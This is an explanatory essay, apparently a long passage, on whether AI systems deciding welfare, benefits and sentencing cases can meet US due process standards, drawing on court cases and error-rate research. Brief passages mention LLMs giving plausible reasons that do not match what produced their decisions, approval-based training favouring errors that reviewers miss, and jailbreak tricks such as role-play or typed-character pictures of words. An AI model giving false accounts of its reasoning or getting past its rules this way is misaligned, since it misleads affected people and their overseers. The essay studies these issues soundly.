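# Can AI decision-makers guarantee due process as human decision-makers are expected to?

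## What due process requires of a decision-maker

Due process is the legal guarantee that a government will follow a fair procedure before it deprives someone of life, liberty or property. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment binds the federal government to this guarantee, and the Fourteenth binds the states. Procedural due process concerns how the government decides, while substantive due process limits what it may do, whatever procedure it follows. Only procedural due process is at issue here. Courts worked out its rules for human officials and judges, but governments now leave some of the same decisions wholly or partly to computers.

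Kimber Taylor, who lives in Florida, had a newborn son when the state wrote to say that their Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, would end. The letter did not include a reason. Both of them still qualified, because Medicaid protects young children and women who have recently given birth from losing coverage over income. Taylor did not know this, and she believed the state's call center when it told her that she made too much money. She ended up with medical bills that Medicaid did not cover. Less than six months later, the state told her again that they would lose coverage. Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026) tell her story in *Case Explainer*. They work for the National Health Law Program, which brought the lawsuit in which she testified.

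In January 2026, after a six-day trial, the federal judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled that Florida's Medicaid termination letters "border on the incomprehensible" and violate due process. The letters left out the household size and income figure that the state had used, so families could not check the calculation. Howard ordered the state to supply both, along with the income limit it had applied. Florida had argued that people could get the missing information by telephone, but its call center blocked 54% of the calls it received. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on November 4, 2026. The case concerns hundreds of thousands of people (Venkatasubban, 2026, *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*).

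Slaw's *Due Process and the Rule of Law Under Attack* quotes a book on due process by Duke law professor Brandon Garrett, which lists three basic protections. The government must give notice of what it intends to do, let the person respond, and have someone neutral hear both sides before deciding. The main issue in Taylor's case was notice, but the case also shows how the other two protections depend on it. Florida offered hearings to people who asked for one, but Taylor had been told that she earned too much, and as far as she could tell, she had no reason to ask.

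### Which decisions the guarantee covers

The clauses restrict governments when their decisions deprive a person of life, liberty or property. Arrest and imprisonment are obvious deprivations of liberty. Property has a broader meaning here than in everyday use. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court treated welfare payments as a legal entitlement for everyone who qualifies, and remarked that it may be realistic to regard them as more like property than a gift. The same reasoning covers disability benefits, a driver's license, a medical license, and a government job from which the employer may dismiss someone only for cause.

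The Due Process Clauses do not cover most private decisions. A bank that turns down a loan or a company that rejects a job applicant may break a statute or contract, but it does not violate the Clauses, whether a manager or a computer program made the choice. A state that uses a company's software to stop payments is still bound by the Clauses, because the state itself is stopping the payments. In European data protection law, by contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq points out in *A Right to a Human Decision*, a 2020 law review article, that this right applies to private bodies as well as some public ones.

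The nearest European equivalent of due process is the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Lawyers in Britain and the Commonwealth speak of natural justice or procedural fairness, which likewise require a chance to be heard and an unbiased decision-maker.

### How much procedure: *Goldberg* and *Mathews*

*Goldberg* began with twenty New Yorkers whose welfare the city had stopped or was about to stop. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counseling, though he said he did not use drugs. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with that person. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the city sent the recipient a letter explaining its reasons. The recipient had seven days to request a review by a more senior official and could submit a written statement,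 but could appear in person and question witnesses only after the payments had stopped.

The Supreme Court held that this was too little. Its main reason was need: cutting off welfare during a dispute may take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits." It also doubted that people on welfare could argue their cases well on paper, and it noted that someone who writes in cannot adjust the argument to whatever seems to trouble the official. The justices endorsed the lower court's view that the chance of "honest error or irritable misjudgment" was too great to end aid without a hearing. Before the payments stop, the recipient must have:

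- timely notice with detailed reasons;
- a chance to confront adverse witnesses and to present arguments and evidence orally;
- a lawyer, if the recipient hires one;
- an impartial decision-maker, who took no part in the decision under review;
- a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing;
- a statement of the reasons and of the evidence behind them.

The last item supports the one before it, because an official gives reasons to show that the decision rested on the rules and the evidence. The statement can be short, and the Court did not require formal findings, but it serves this purpose only if it is true.

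Justice Hugo Black dissented. He objected that the ruling would force the government to keep paying people it was sure it did not owe, including some frauds, until it had held a hearing for each. He also thought the majority was simply weighing interests by its own sense of fairness, so no one could predict how the Court would weigh them in later cases. Six years later, the Court weighed them in the government's favor.

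According to the opinion in his case, reproduced on FindLaw, George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health. He answered that he was no better and named his doctors. After obtaining reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote to him that it had tentatively found that his disability had ended. It explained why and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. The agency confirmed its finding, and in July the Social Security Administration notified him that his benefits would stop after that month. Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider and then had a hearing before an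 administrative law judge. Instead he sued, arguing that under *Goldberg* he was entitled to a hearing before his benefits stopped.

Two lower courts agreed with him. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), did not. Its opinion contains the test that American courts still use to work out how much procedure a person is due. A court weighs three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action will affect;
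2. the risk of an erroneous deprivation of that interest through the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Roughly, due process requires an extra safeguard when the harm it would prevent (the reduction in the risk of error, multiplied by how much a person stands to lose) outweighs its cost. The Court did not assign numbers to these factors, and it warned that cost alone is not decisive. The second factor includes both the risk of error and how much the safeguard would reduce it, so a high error rate entitles someone to a hearing only if the hearing is likely to catch the errors.

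Each factor favored Eldridge less than it had favored the New Yorkers. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the Court assumed that most people who lose them have other means of support, although it conceded that a worker whose benefits were wrongly stopped could wait more than a year for a final decision. The question was mainly medical, and the justices thought doctors' written reports could settle it fairly reliably, with less need to judge whether a witness was telling the truth. Eldridge's representative could see the whole file, and Eldridge knew the agency's tentative reasons in time to answer them. Giving everyone a hearing before stopping their benefits would cost money, possibly at the expense of other claimants.

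Groups supporting Eldridge pointed to how often the agency's decisions were reversed on appeal. The reversal rates before the Court ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same system, depending on which cases were counted. The rate was 58.6% among reconsideration decisions that people appealed further and 12.2% among all denials of benefits. About three quarters of the reversals in the 12.2% figure came at the reconsideration stage, which took a median of two months, and excluding them as short deprivations lowers the rate to 3.3%. The Court called such statistics relevant but not controlling. People could add new evidence at every stage, and 30% to 40% of the appealed cases in 1973 involved a fresh medical examination, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

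None of these numbers is a true error rate. The 58.6% covers only people who kept going, who may also have had strong cases. The two lower figures have the opposite flaw because they count everyone who gave up as correctly refused, including someone in Taylor's position who believes a wrong explanation and never appeals. The same problem arises when judging any decision-maker, human or AI, by how often its decisions are overturned.

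In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court wrote that procedural rules are shaped by the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." That sentence matters most in the opinion for comparing machines with people. Under it, a procedure that works for most disability claimants is constitutional even if it fails some of them badly. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that, in the meantime, the lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, their furniture had been repossessed, and the parents and children had slept in one bed.

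That does not let a government dismiss every error as an exception. Florida tried to in Taylor's case, telling the court that the mistakes described at trial amounted to four cases out of four million. But after extensive testimony about how the state reached its decisions, Howard was convinced that "a significant risk of error exists throughout the process," as Avery and colleagues quote the ruling. Four mothers were enough as witnesses because the errors in their cases came from how the system ordinarily ran.

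### A fair procedure is not a correct result

*Mathews* also establishes that guaranteeing due process means guaranteeing a fair procedure, not a correct result. The Court upheld a system that it knew made mistakes, some of which would take more than a year to correct. A person who gets a fair procedure and still wrongly loses has not suffered a constitutional violation for that reason alone. Even if Florida had been right about every family, sending letters that nobody could understand would still have been unconstitutional. Requiring AI systems never to err before they may decide anything would therefore hold them to a standard that the law has never applied to officials or judges.

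Accuracy still matters because the risk of erroneous deprivation is one of the three factors, and a sufficiently unreliable decision procedure can fail on that ground. But a low error rate does not replace notice or an answer to the person's arguments. Garrett told Slaw that one reason for writing the book was growing skepticism that fairness, as opposed to getting the right outcome, should matter at all. The Due Process Clauses do not allow a government to give up fairness entirely in exchange for accuracy, even when an AI system's good record makes that trade attractive.

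### What the law presumes about the people who decide

Courts presume that officials are fit to decide a case, rather than making them prove it each time. Wisconsin's medical licensing board investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, and then proposed to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his license. A lower court thought that the board could not fairly judge charges arising from its own investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), finding that Larkin had not shown enough risk of bias. It held that anyone who makes that argument must overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity in those serving as adjudicators" and show that, on a realistic view of human psychology and weakness, the arrangement carries too great a risk of bias or prejudgment.

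Some arrangements defeat the presumption, and the classic one is a financial stake in the outcome. In the early 1920s the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village, tried people from all over the county for possessing alcohol. He collected $12 in costs for each conviction and nothing for an acquittal, which came to $696.35 over about seven months, on top of his salary. The village also took a share of the fines, and the mayor had said openly that he would keep the court going if the village needed the money. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed one of the convictions because the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge." It did not find that the mayor had been dishonest, and it accepted that people of the highest honor might do the job without injustice. A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio*, the Court upheld a conviction by another mayor,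 who drew a fixed salary whether defendants won or lost and had only a remote connection to the fines.

Both rules rest on what judges think they know about people. Centuries of experience have given courts a rough sense of how far to trust an official's conscience and concern for reputation, and when to worry about the official's financial interests. It is not obvious how either rule applies to software. A program takes no fee for a conviction, though the company that sells it may well have a stake in how it performs. Nor can a program be honest in the sense used in *Withrow*. The presumption in that case is also only of good faith, not competence. Courts have never presumed that an adjudicator gets the facts right, which is why there are hearings and appeals.

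### Formulas, learned models and language models

"AI" covers systems that decide in quite different ways, and they raise different problems for due process. Three kinds matter here.

The oldest kind of automated decision-maker is the fixed formula. People write the rules in advance and a computer applies them, so the same facts always give the same answer. Arkansas adopted one on January 1, 2016, to set how many hours of home care it would give elderly and disabled people. Until then, nurses had used their own discretion. One of the plaintiffs was Ethel Jacobs of West Helena, who was 90, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). A federal judge found that the state had not given adequate notice of the new method, a ruling that affected more than 7,000 people. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts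 your health care*, Arkansas regarded the old system as open to favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and called the new assessment "much more objective." People who received care replied that there was little evidence of such favoritism.

A statistical model learned from data gets its rules from past cases instead of from a person. A program examines many cases whose outcomes are known and adjusts the weight it gives each factor until its predictions fit those outcomes. Courts use models of this kind to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Huq calls the general technique machine learning, and in 2020 judged it suitable for decisions that come in large numbers with plenty of historical data, such as welfare, bail and sentencing, but not for many of the questions that civil and criminal trials resolve.

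Large language models (LLMs) have since made that limit less clear. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. Unlike a formula or a risk score, it can take in a claimant's letter or a medical file in whatever form it arrives and produce a decision with written reasons. But the LLM generates those reasons as part of its output, and they may not match what produced the decision.

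How much a person can find out depends only partly on which of the three kinds is used. A person can check a formula by hand unless the government or its supplier keeps it secret. Some learned models, but not all, are simple enough for a person to read every factor and its weight. Garrett, in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), argues that governments should use only readable systems where liberty or property is at stake, because a system that hides its factors "offers no notice."

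What an agency does with the output also matters. An AI decision-maker's output settles a person's case, either outright or unless a human steps in, while a decision aid's output is something a human official weighs before deciding. The Arkansas formula was a decision-maker because it set the hours. The risk score in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin sentencing case, was an aid. As Huq recounts, the state's supreme court held that due process forbids treating such a score as "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

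The line between an aid and a decision-maker is less firm in practice than on paper. If a judge always follows the score, the score has become the decision-maker, even though the rules haven't changed. People are also involved at some point in every system, so Huq suggests that arguments over a right to a human decision are really about when they take part. In Arkansas, people chose the formula and a human judge later ruled on the state's use of it, but the state had removed the nurse's judgment from the step that set each person's hours.

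## The argument that AI cannot guarantee due process

The Arkansas ruling dealt with one formula and the notice the state gave about it. In *Position: AI's growing due process problem*, Sunayana Rane (2025) defends the far broader claim that governments cannot hand such decisions to today's AI at all without violating the guarantee of due process. Rane, a computer scientist at Princeton who also had a post at the University of Chicago Law School, published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference. She wrote it for other AI researchers and urges them to help courts understand these systems.

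### The premises and the conclusion

Rane does not number her steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Before a government takes away certain rights or benefits, due process requires it to tell the person why and to give that person a fair chance to contest the decision.
2. A person can contest a decision only by learning the real reason for it, in terms that someone without technical training can understand.
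3. Companies often keep the workings of their AI systems secret, and courts have allowed it.
4. Even with full disclosure, nobody can fully explain why a modern AI system reached a particular decision, including the people who built it.
5. AI models show "wildly unpredictable behavior far outside the expected distribution for human decision-makers."

The conclusion of this argument is that current AI cannot guarantee due process as the law expects human decision-makers to, so governments should not use it for decisions that require due process.

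If due process requires giving people the real reason for a decision, and nobody can supply that reason when an AI decides, then AI cannot guarantee due process. This holds even if the system rarely errs and its owner discloses everything, though secrecy makes the problem worse in practice. The claim that AI behaves unpredictably is a separate argument, because it concerns how good the decisions are rather than whether a person can challenge them.

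Much depends on how full the explanation has to be. Rane wants to know what caused a particular output for a particular person. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, ask for much less. They point out that human decision-making can be a black box too, and that officials are not legally required to give complete explanations. In their view, an agency could probably satisfy the courts by explaining in general terms how it designed its system and what data it uses. That seems too little for someone like Juan DeJesus, the New Yorker who lost his welfare for refusing drug counseling. A general description of a model would not have told him why the city stopped his payments, and *Goldberg* entitled him to reasons in his own case. But the Court in *Goldberg* also accepted a short statement, so it cannot have required a full causal account, which no official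 could give of their own thinking either.

In reply to the comparison with people, Rane writes that humans lie too, but others can hold them to account for it, and people can usually rely on each other to mean the same things by the same words. She also objects that nobody can cross-examine an AI system. This objection works better against a decision aid than against a decision-maker, because people can't cross-examine a human judge either. *Goldberg* does let them confront the witnesses against them, and a risk score given to a judge is rather like a witness.

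Her comparison is also uneven, because it sets how AI systems actually behave against what the law requires of people. The law required the mayor of North College Hill to be impartial, but he earned $12 from each conviction. A fair comparison would set the actual conduct of AI systems against that of the officials they would replace.

### What disclosure would cure

Disclosure would solve the problem of secrecy. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court let the company behind the COMPAS risk score keep its method as a trade secret, so even the judges could not find out how the score weighed its factors. Rane compares this with Coca-Cola, which keeps its formula secret but still has to print the ingredients and a nutrition label on every bottle. She thinks the case for a label is stronger for AI decisions, because people can choose whether to drink a soda but not whether an AI makes decisions about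 them.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to get around the secrecy of COMPAS by partly reconstructing it from its outputs. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica had reported that the score was biased against Black defendants, but its analysis assumed that the score changed linearly with age. Rudin and colleagues found that it apparently did not, although its creator had said it did. Once they subtracted their own estimate of the age effect, the score did not necessarily depend on race. They also found many defendants with long criminal histories and low scores, which suggests that the underlying records often contain mistakes. Rane treats the racial bias as established. The reconstruction makes the bias less certain, but it strengthens her complaint about secrecy, because researchers who had studied the score closely still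 had to guess what was in it.

Disclosure does much less to address premise 4. Rane calls the conflict between due process and unexplainable models "a true incompatibility" that more transparency regulation cannot fix. A deep neural network consists of a vast number of numerical weights, and a claimant would learn nothing from them if they were published.

A formula that experts can follow may still be useless to the person it affects. Brant Fries, a professor of public health who designs care-assessment systems, accepts that most people cannot easily understand such an algorithm but does not see this as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he says in an article from the University of Michigan IHPI. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, while a person who gets fewer hours of care cannot tell from the number whether the formula worked. Disclosure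 therefore helps most when a lawyer or an independent expert reads the formula on the person's behalf.

Disclosure would not make a system less erratic, but an agency could use published test results to find where the system fails and leave those cases to human decision-makers.

### Which models the argument reaches

Rane considers the main types of AI model separately and asks what a person affected by a decision could learn about it.

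| Type of model | How it reaches a result | What a person could learn, according to Rane |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and combines the results | Which factors counted most, with a plain-English explanation, provided the owner discloses the weights |
| Single decision tree | Asks a series of questions, each depending on the last answer | The whole path to the decision, if the tree is shallow |
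| Random forest | Combines the results of many trees | Little in plain English, though a limit on depth or a picture of one tree might help |
| Deep neural network | Passes the input through many layers of weights | No conclusive reason for a particular decision |
| LLM | Generates text piece by piece | Reasons that sound believable but are "meaningless and often false" |

She does not think readable weights are enough. Even for a basic statistical tool, she wants independent reviewers to ask what data went into it, what its makers assumed, and whether they tested it on held-out cases. She suggests minimum levels of accuracy for regressions and random forests, with the results made public.

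LLMs trouble Rane most because they seem to provide the notice that due process requires. An LLM will explain its decision when asked, in the kind of language a human official would use, and a judge with no technical training may accept that explanation as notice. Rane says, without citing a survey, that most AI researchers would reject the use of an LLM to end someone's disability benefits.

This grading narrows the conclusion. If people can read a regression or a shallow decision tree, a government that uses one can give notice of its reasons, and Rane writes that banning such statistical tools would not make sense. Her position is close to that of Garrett. According to Duke Law, he developed the idea of "interpretable" AI with Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who reconstructed COMPAS.

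Rane further limits her claim with the words "in its current form", and she expects researchers to have better answers in time. Her claim therefore concerns the state of the science in 2025, and it would no longer apply to any system whose real reasons people could extract and state in plain English.

The two court cases she relies on don't test the harder part of her argument. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho successfully challenged cuts to their care budgets, which a statistical model had calculated with a spreadsheet. COMPAS is more elaborate, but Coglianese and Lai describe it as a non-learning algorithm. Both cases are good evidence that secrecy and bad notices harm people. They provide no evidence about deep networks or LLMs, and in the Idaho case a court was able to order the remedy.

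### The evidence for "wildly unpredictable behavior"

Rane supports the claim about unpredictable behavior with three press reports and no measurements. The first, from *The Guardian*, is about algorithms that cut people's home care, including that of a man with cerebral palsy. The cuts were cruel, but their cruelty does not show that the algorithms behaved unpredictably. In Arkansas, a lawsuit revealed that the company implementing the state's tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the care hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). People made an ordinary coding mistake, and the computer applied it exactly as written.

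The second report is about Facebook. In 2021, after viewers watched a tabloid's video of Black men in altercations with white civilians and police officers, an automatic message invited them to "keep seeing videos about Primates." Facebook apologized and turned the feature off, AP reported. This mistake comes closest to what Rane describes, because it is hard to imagine an employee making it by accident. But Facebook is a private company, and the label did not decide anyone's case.

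The third concerns a self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to NPR's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), federal investigators found that the car could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and that it wrongly predicted her path. An attentive driver would be unlikely to have this difficulty. The investigators also found that the design did not account for jaywalkers, an engineer's oversight, and police had determined that the person supervising the car was watching a television show.

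Three incidents cannot show that behavior lies "far outside the expected distribution" for humans. That would require records of how people and an AI system decide the same set of cases, and a measure of how much their decisions differ. Rane has none of these. Other researchers have since made such comparisons, but on puzzles and everyday reasoning rather than legal decisions.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They had answers from more than 1,700 people and two AI models, one at three levels of effort. For each wrong answer, they searched for a small change to the correct rule that would produce exactly that answer. They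 found one for about half of the human errors and slightly more than half of the models' errors.

Within that half, the mistakes looked alike. People and models both oversimplified and settled on rules that fitted only some of the examples. When the researchers trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors, the classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers did not reliably beat guessing for the model setups that were more accurate than people. However, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Their success rates on each puzzle had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' correlations with one another ranged from 0.49 to 0.82.

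For due process, which cases an AI gets wrong may matter as much as what kind of errors it makes. A supervisor who double-checks the cases that people find hard would often check the wrong ones. The study also does not rule out Rane's suspicion, because its method could not reproduce the other half of the errors, and any alien mistakes would be among those.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) reports that small changes in wording also affect how well both people and LLMs reason. The researchers gave short everyday problems to 142 people and 46 LLMs. In one, someone turns on the stove, and the respondent has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both groups did well when the soup was on the stove, but badly when it was on the table, where the answer is colder. People averaged only 71% overall. A second group of people retook the questions they had missed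 and tended to repeat their errors, which makes inattention an unlikely explanation. Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, but their answers matched the human pattern less closely than those of some weaker models.

The 2026 paper *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, however, found that models and people often made different types of mistakes on memory tests, even when they failed on the same trial. When asked to recall a string of digits, a model often returned the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely do.

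So the difference in kind is real on some tasks but small on others, and "far outside" overstates what anyone has measured. Nobody can tell from these results how an AI system would err on a disability claim.

### Why strange mistakes would matter

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give the complaint a better basis. They are concerned that societies have spent a very long time learning to catch human mistakes and have no such experience with AI. For example, casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they do the same task for too long, and hospital staff write on the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments after it. They also cite double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts. They do not argue that AI errs more often than people, or with worse results.

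All of these rely on knowing roughly when people go wrong. Schneier and Sanders write that human errors come at the edges of a person's knowledge and tend to cluster, so one mistake in a calculus problem suggests there will be more. People also make more mistakes when they are tired, and they often say when they don't know something. According to Schneier and Sanders, an LLM may be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it will be equally confident about both. A reviewer therefore gets none of the usual warning signs.

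A difference in kind between human and machine errors would matter legally because the second *Mathews* factor includes the probable value of safeguards, and a safeguard that works well against one kind of error may be almost useless against another. For example, a hearing that reliably exposes a caseworker's carelessness might not expose an error that a machine makes with high confidence.

Schneier and Sanders concede that LLMs resemble people in several ways. LLMs give different answers when a question is reworded, as people do in opinion polls. They retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle, perhaps as people do. Many of the tricks that make an LLM break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people. Others do not, such as spelling out dangerous words as pictures made of typed characters, which one group used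 to get forbidden answers. The essay consists mostly of examples from early 2025, and it gives no data for its claim that LLM errors do not cluster by topic. Still, its argument depends on how well people catch LLMs' absurd mistakes, not on how often LLMs make them.

There are more specific reasons to think people will catch fewer of an AI's errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI systems that carry out AI safety research, describes "alien mistakes" that reviewers may not recognize. It adds that developers train these systems on human approval, which rewards output that looks right to a human judge. If so, the errors that survive training will tend to be those people do not notice.

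Omissions are a further problem in legal work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes errors in a document from errors of omission. A lawyer can discover an invented citation by looking it up, but if the AI has left out a controlling precedent or an important fact, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. The reviewer would have to redo the whole job to find it. Human drafters also leave things out, so this weakens review of their work too.

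Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton explain why it might be useful for humans and machines to make different mistakes. Suppose a dermatologist and a machine are each 90% accurate at recognizing skin cancer from a mole, but err on different patients. If a biopsy follows whenever either one flags a mole, the patient is safer than with one of them alone, though some biopsies will be unnecessary. Two doctors who trained in the same way would be more likely to miss the same cancers. An agency gets this benefit only if the human reaches an independent judgment. A reviewer who only checks the machine's conclusion for something odd may miss the errors that a fresh decision would have exposed.

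### The view that only the error rate matters

Coglianese and Lai begin with the errors that human officials make because of tiredness, bias and selective attention. They accept that AI tools are also imperfect, but think a tool should be judged by whether it does better than people at a particular task. Research they cite suggests that algorithms could reduce pretrial jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. They add that correcting an error in one algorithm may be easier than retraining many people.

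They argue that automated decisions would "likely pass muster quite easily" under *Mathews* if automation reduced errors and increased efficiency. They also suggest that due process might eventually require agencies to use automated tools. Huq's proposal of a right to a well-calibrated machine decision is consistent with this view. If this view is right, it does not matter whether a mistake is strange, since a mother who wrongly loses Medicaid is no better off if the error is one a human might have made.

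*Mathews v. Eldridge* gives them a good deal of support. Its rule about "the generality of cases" favors whichever system does better on average, even if some of its rare errors are bizarre. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion (1976) also gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgment that their program's procedures are fair. An agency that had carefully tested an AI system and found it better than its staff could ask for the same deference.

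But the test also weighs additional safeguards. If an AI system makes fewer errors than the caseworkers it replaced, and a cheap check would halve its errors, the better record would not excuse the agency from adding the check.

Coglianese and Lai consider more than the error rate. They would rule out automation where an agency lacks the money and expertise, cannot state its goal with mathematical precision, or has too little data about the kind of people it is judging. No dataset, for example, can establish whether a defendant drove a red Corvette through a given intersection on a given day. They also tell administrators to ask how serious the remaining errors would be and whether some people would suffer more of them than others.

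Nicholas Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes a more recent version of the optimistic case. Agencies could use AI to process large numbers of claims, and courts and the public could use it to examine the decisions. Because an agency can reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. Caputo would have courts defer to agencies on the condition that they have audited their AI for accuracy and fairness, rather than trust a good average without checking.

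### A formula for residual error

Coglianese and Lai are mainly concerned with how often the decision-maker errs, and Schneier and Sanders with how often someone catches the error. A person who wrongly loses benefits needs at least one of the two to go well. Residual error, meaning the errors left after appeal, review and other safeguards have done their work, depends on both:

$$R = \sum_i r_i\,(1 - c_i)$$

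Here $r_i$ is the share of all cases in which the decision-maker makes an error of kind $i$, and $c_i$ is the share of those errors that the safeguards correct. The formula multiplies the rate of each kind of error by the share that goes uncorrected, then adds the results.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the formula. Human officials err in 10% of cases, and the safeguards catch half of their errors. An AI system errs in 8% of cases, making familiar errors in 2% and unfamiliar errors in 6%. The safeguards catch half of the familiar errors but only a tenth of the unfamiliar ones.

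| Decision-maker (invented figures) | Errors per 100 cases | Errors left per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 10 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| AI, existing safeguards | 2 familiar + 6 unfamiliar | (2 × 0.5) + (6 × 0.9) = 6.4 |
| AI, new safeguards that catch half of the unfamiliar errors | 2 familiar + 6 unfamiliar | (2 × 0.5) + (6 × 0.5) = 4 |

The AI system makes fewer errors than the officials but leaves more people with a wrong decision, because the safeguards catch a smaller share of its errors. If new safeguards caught a third of the unfamiliar errors, the AI system and the officials would each leave 5% of people with a wrong decision. If they caught more, the AI system would leave fewer people with a wrong decision than the officials. The new safeguards could therefore be much less effective than the old ones are against human errors, and the AI system would still match the officials.

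An agency could also match the officials' rate of uncorrected errors by making the AI more accurate. With the same mix of errors and the existing safeguards, 80% of the system's errors go uncorrected, so its overall error rate would have to fall from 8% to 6.25%. If that rate fell below 5%, the system would leave fewer wrong decisions than the officials even if nobody caught any of its mistakes, however strange they were. Greater accuracy therefore weakens Rane's complaint that models behave unpredictably, but not her complaint that nobody can explain them.

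Real values for the share of errors caught are hard to find, and a half may be too high. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted patient messages that contained planted errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. They did about equally well on omissions and factual errors. The experiment covered medical messages, and it does not show what share the same physicians would have caught in a colleague's draft, which is the comparison the formula needs.

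The share of errors caught also combines two steps, noticing an error and correcting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the main US food-aid program, models them separately. In the simulation, AI checks for errors and flags 80% of those it is able to detect. Human reviewers then correct 80% of the real errors among its flags, so 64% of the detectable errors get fixed. If either rate drops to 60%, only 48% do. It made little difference which rate dropped. With AI flags as the only review, 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target for payment errors in both cases. Adding ordinary human review, which can find errors the AI did not flag, raised the number to 25 when detection was worse and 24 when correction was worse.

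One in five flags in that simulation was a false alarm. The formula leaves these out because it assumes that a safeguard never turns a right decision into a wrong one. Human reviewers sometimes make that mistake, and a full count would include those errors.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every error as equally bad. Coglianese and Lai point out that a postal service might accept a few more misdirected letters in return for much cheaper sorting, but that nobody should make the same trade when looking for safety risks on an offshore oil rig. A benefits agency's errors also vary in severity. Paying someone $20 too much is less serious than stopping the care that lets a disabled person live at home. Errors could be weighted by severity. In the invented example, the AI system with new safeguards leaves one familiar error and three unfamiliar ones per 100 cases. If each unfamiliar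 error did twice as much harm, the weighted total would be seven, which is worse than the officials' five. But somebody would have to choose the weights, and people who depend on a benefit may choose differently from the agency that pays for it.

An average error rate also does not show whom the errors affect. The mistake in the Arkansas tool affected people with diabetes or cerebral palsy, and a low error rate across the whole program would not have helped them. Two systems with the same residual error can treat people very differently if one spreads its mistakes widely and the other repeatedly makes them about the same group.

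The formula includes the value of being heard only when a hearing catches an error. Secrecy and missing explanations do lower the share of errors caught, because people who cannot find out why they lost cannot point out what went wrong. But a government would owe people notice and a chance to respond even if the residual error were zero.

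## How much human decision-makers vary and err

Rane's claim that AI models behave far outside the human range depends on how wide that range is. For some decisions it is very wide. Officials who apply the same law to similar people often reach opposite results, and experienced judges get a fair number of answers wrong on questions where researchers can check them.

### How far officials differ on similar cases

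Asylum cases provide the clearest numbers on how much decision-makers vary, because each official applies the same law to many claims. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analyzed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In Miami's immigration court, Colombians had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional office, some asylum officers approved none of their Chinese applicants, while others approved as many as 68%. Applicants' chances in court also varied with the judge's gender and previous career, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

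Differences between the cases cannot easily explain such gaps. TRAC, a nonprofit project that publishes data on immigration judges, explains in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* that when a court assigns cases at random, every judge who hears enough of them gets an equivalent mix. If both Miami judges had decided the same 100 Colombian cases at their usual rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83. If every case has one right answer, one judge is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates must average at least 41.5%. The calculation does not show which judge was wrong more often, and two judges who always agreed could both be wrong.

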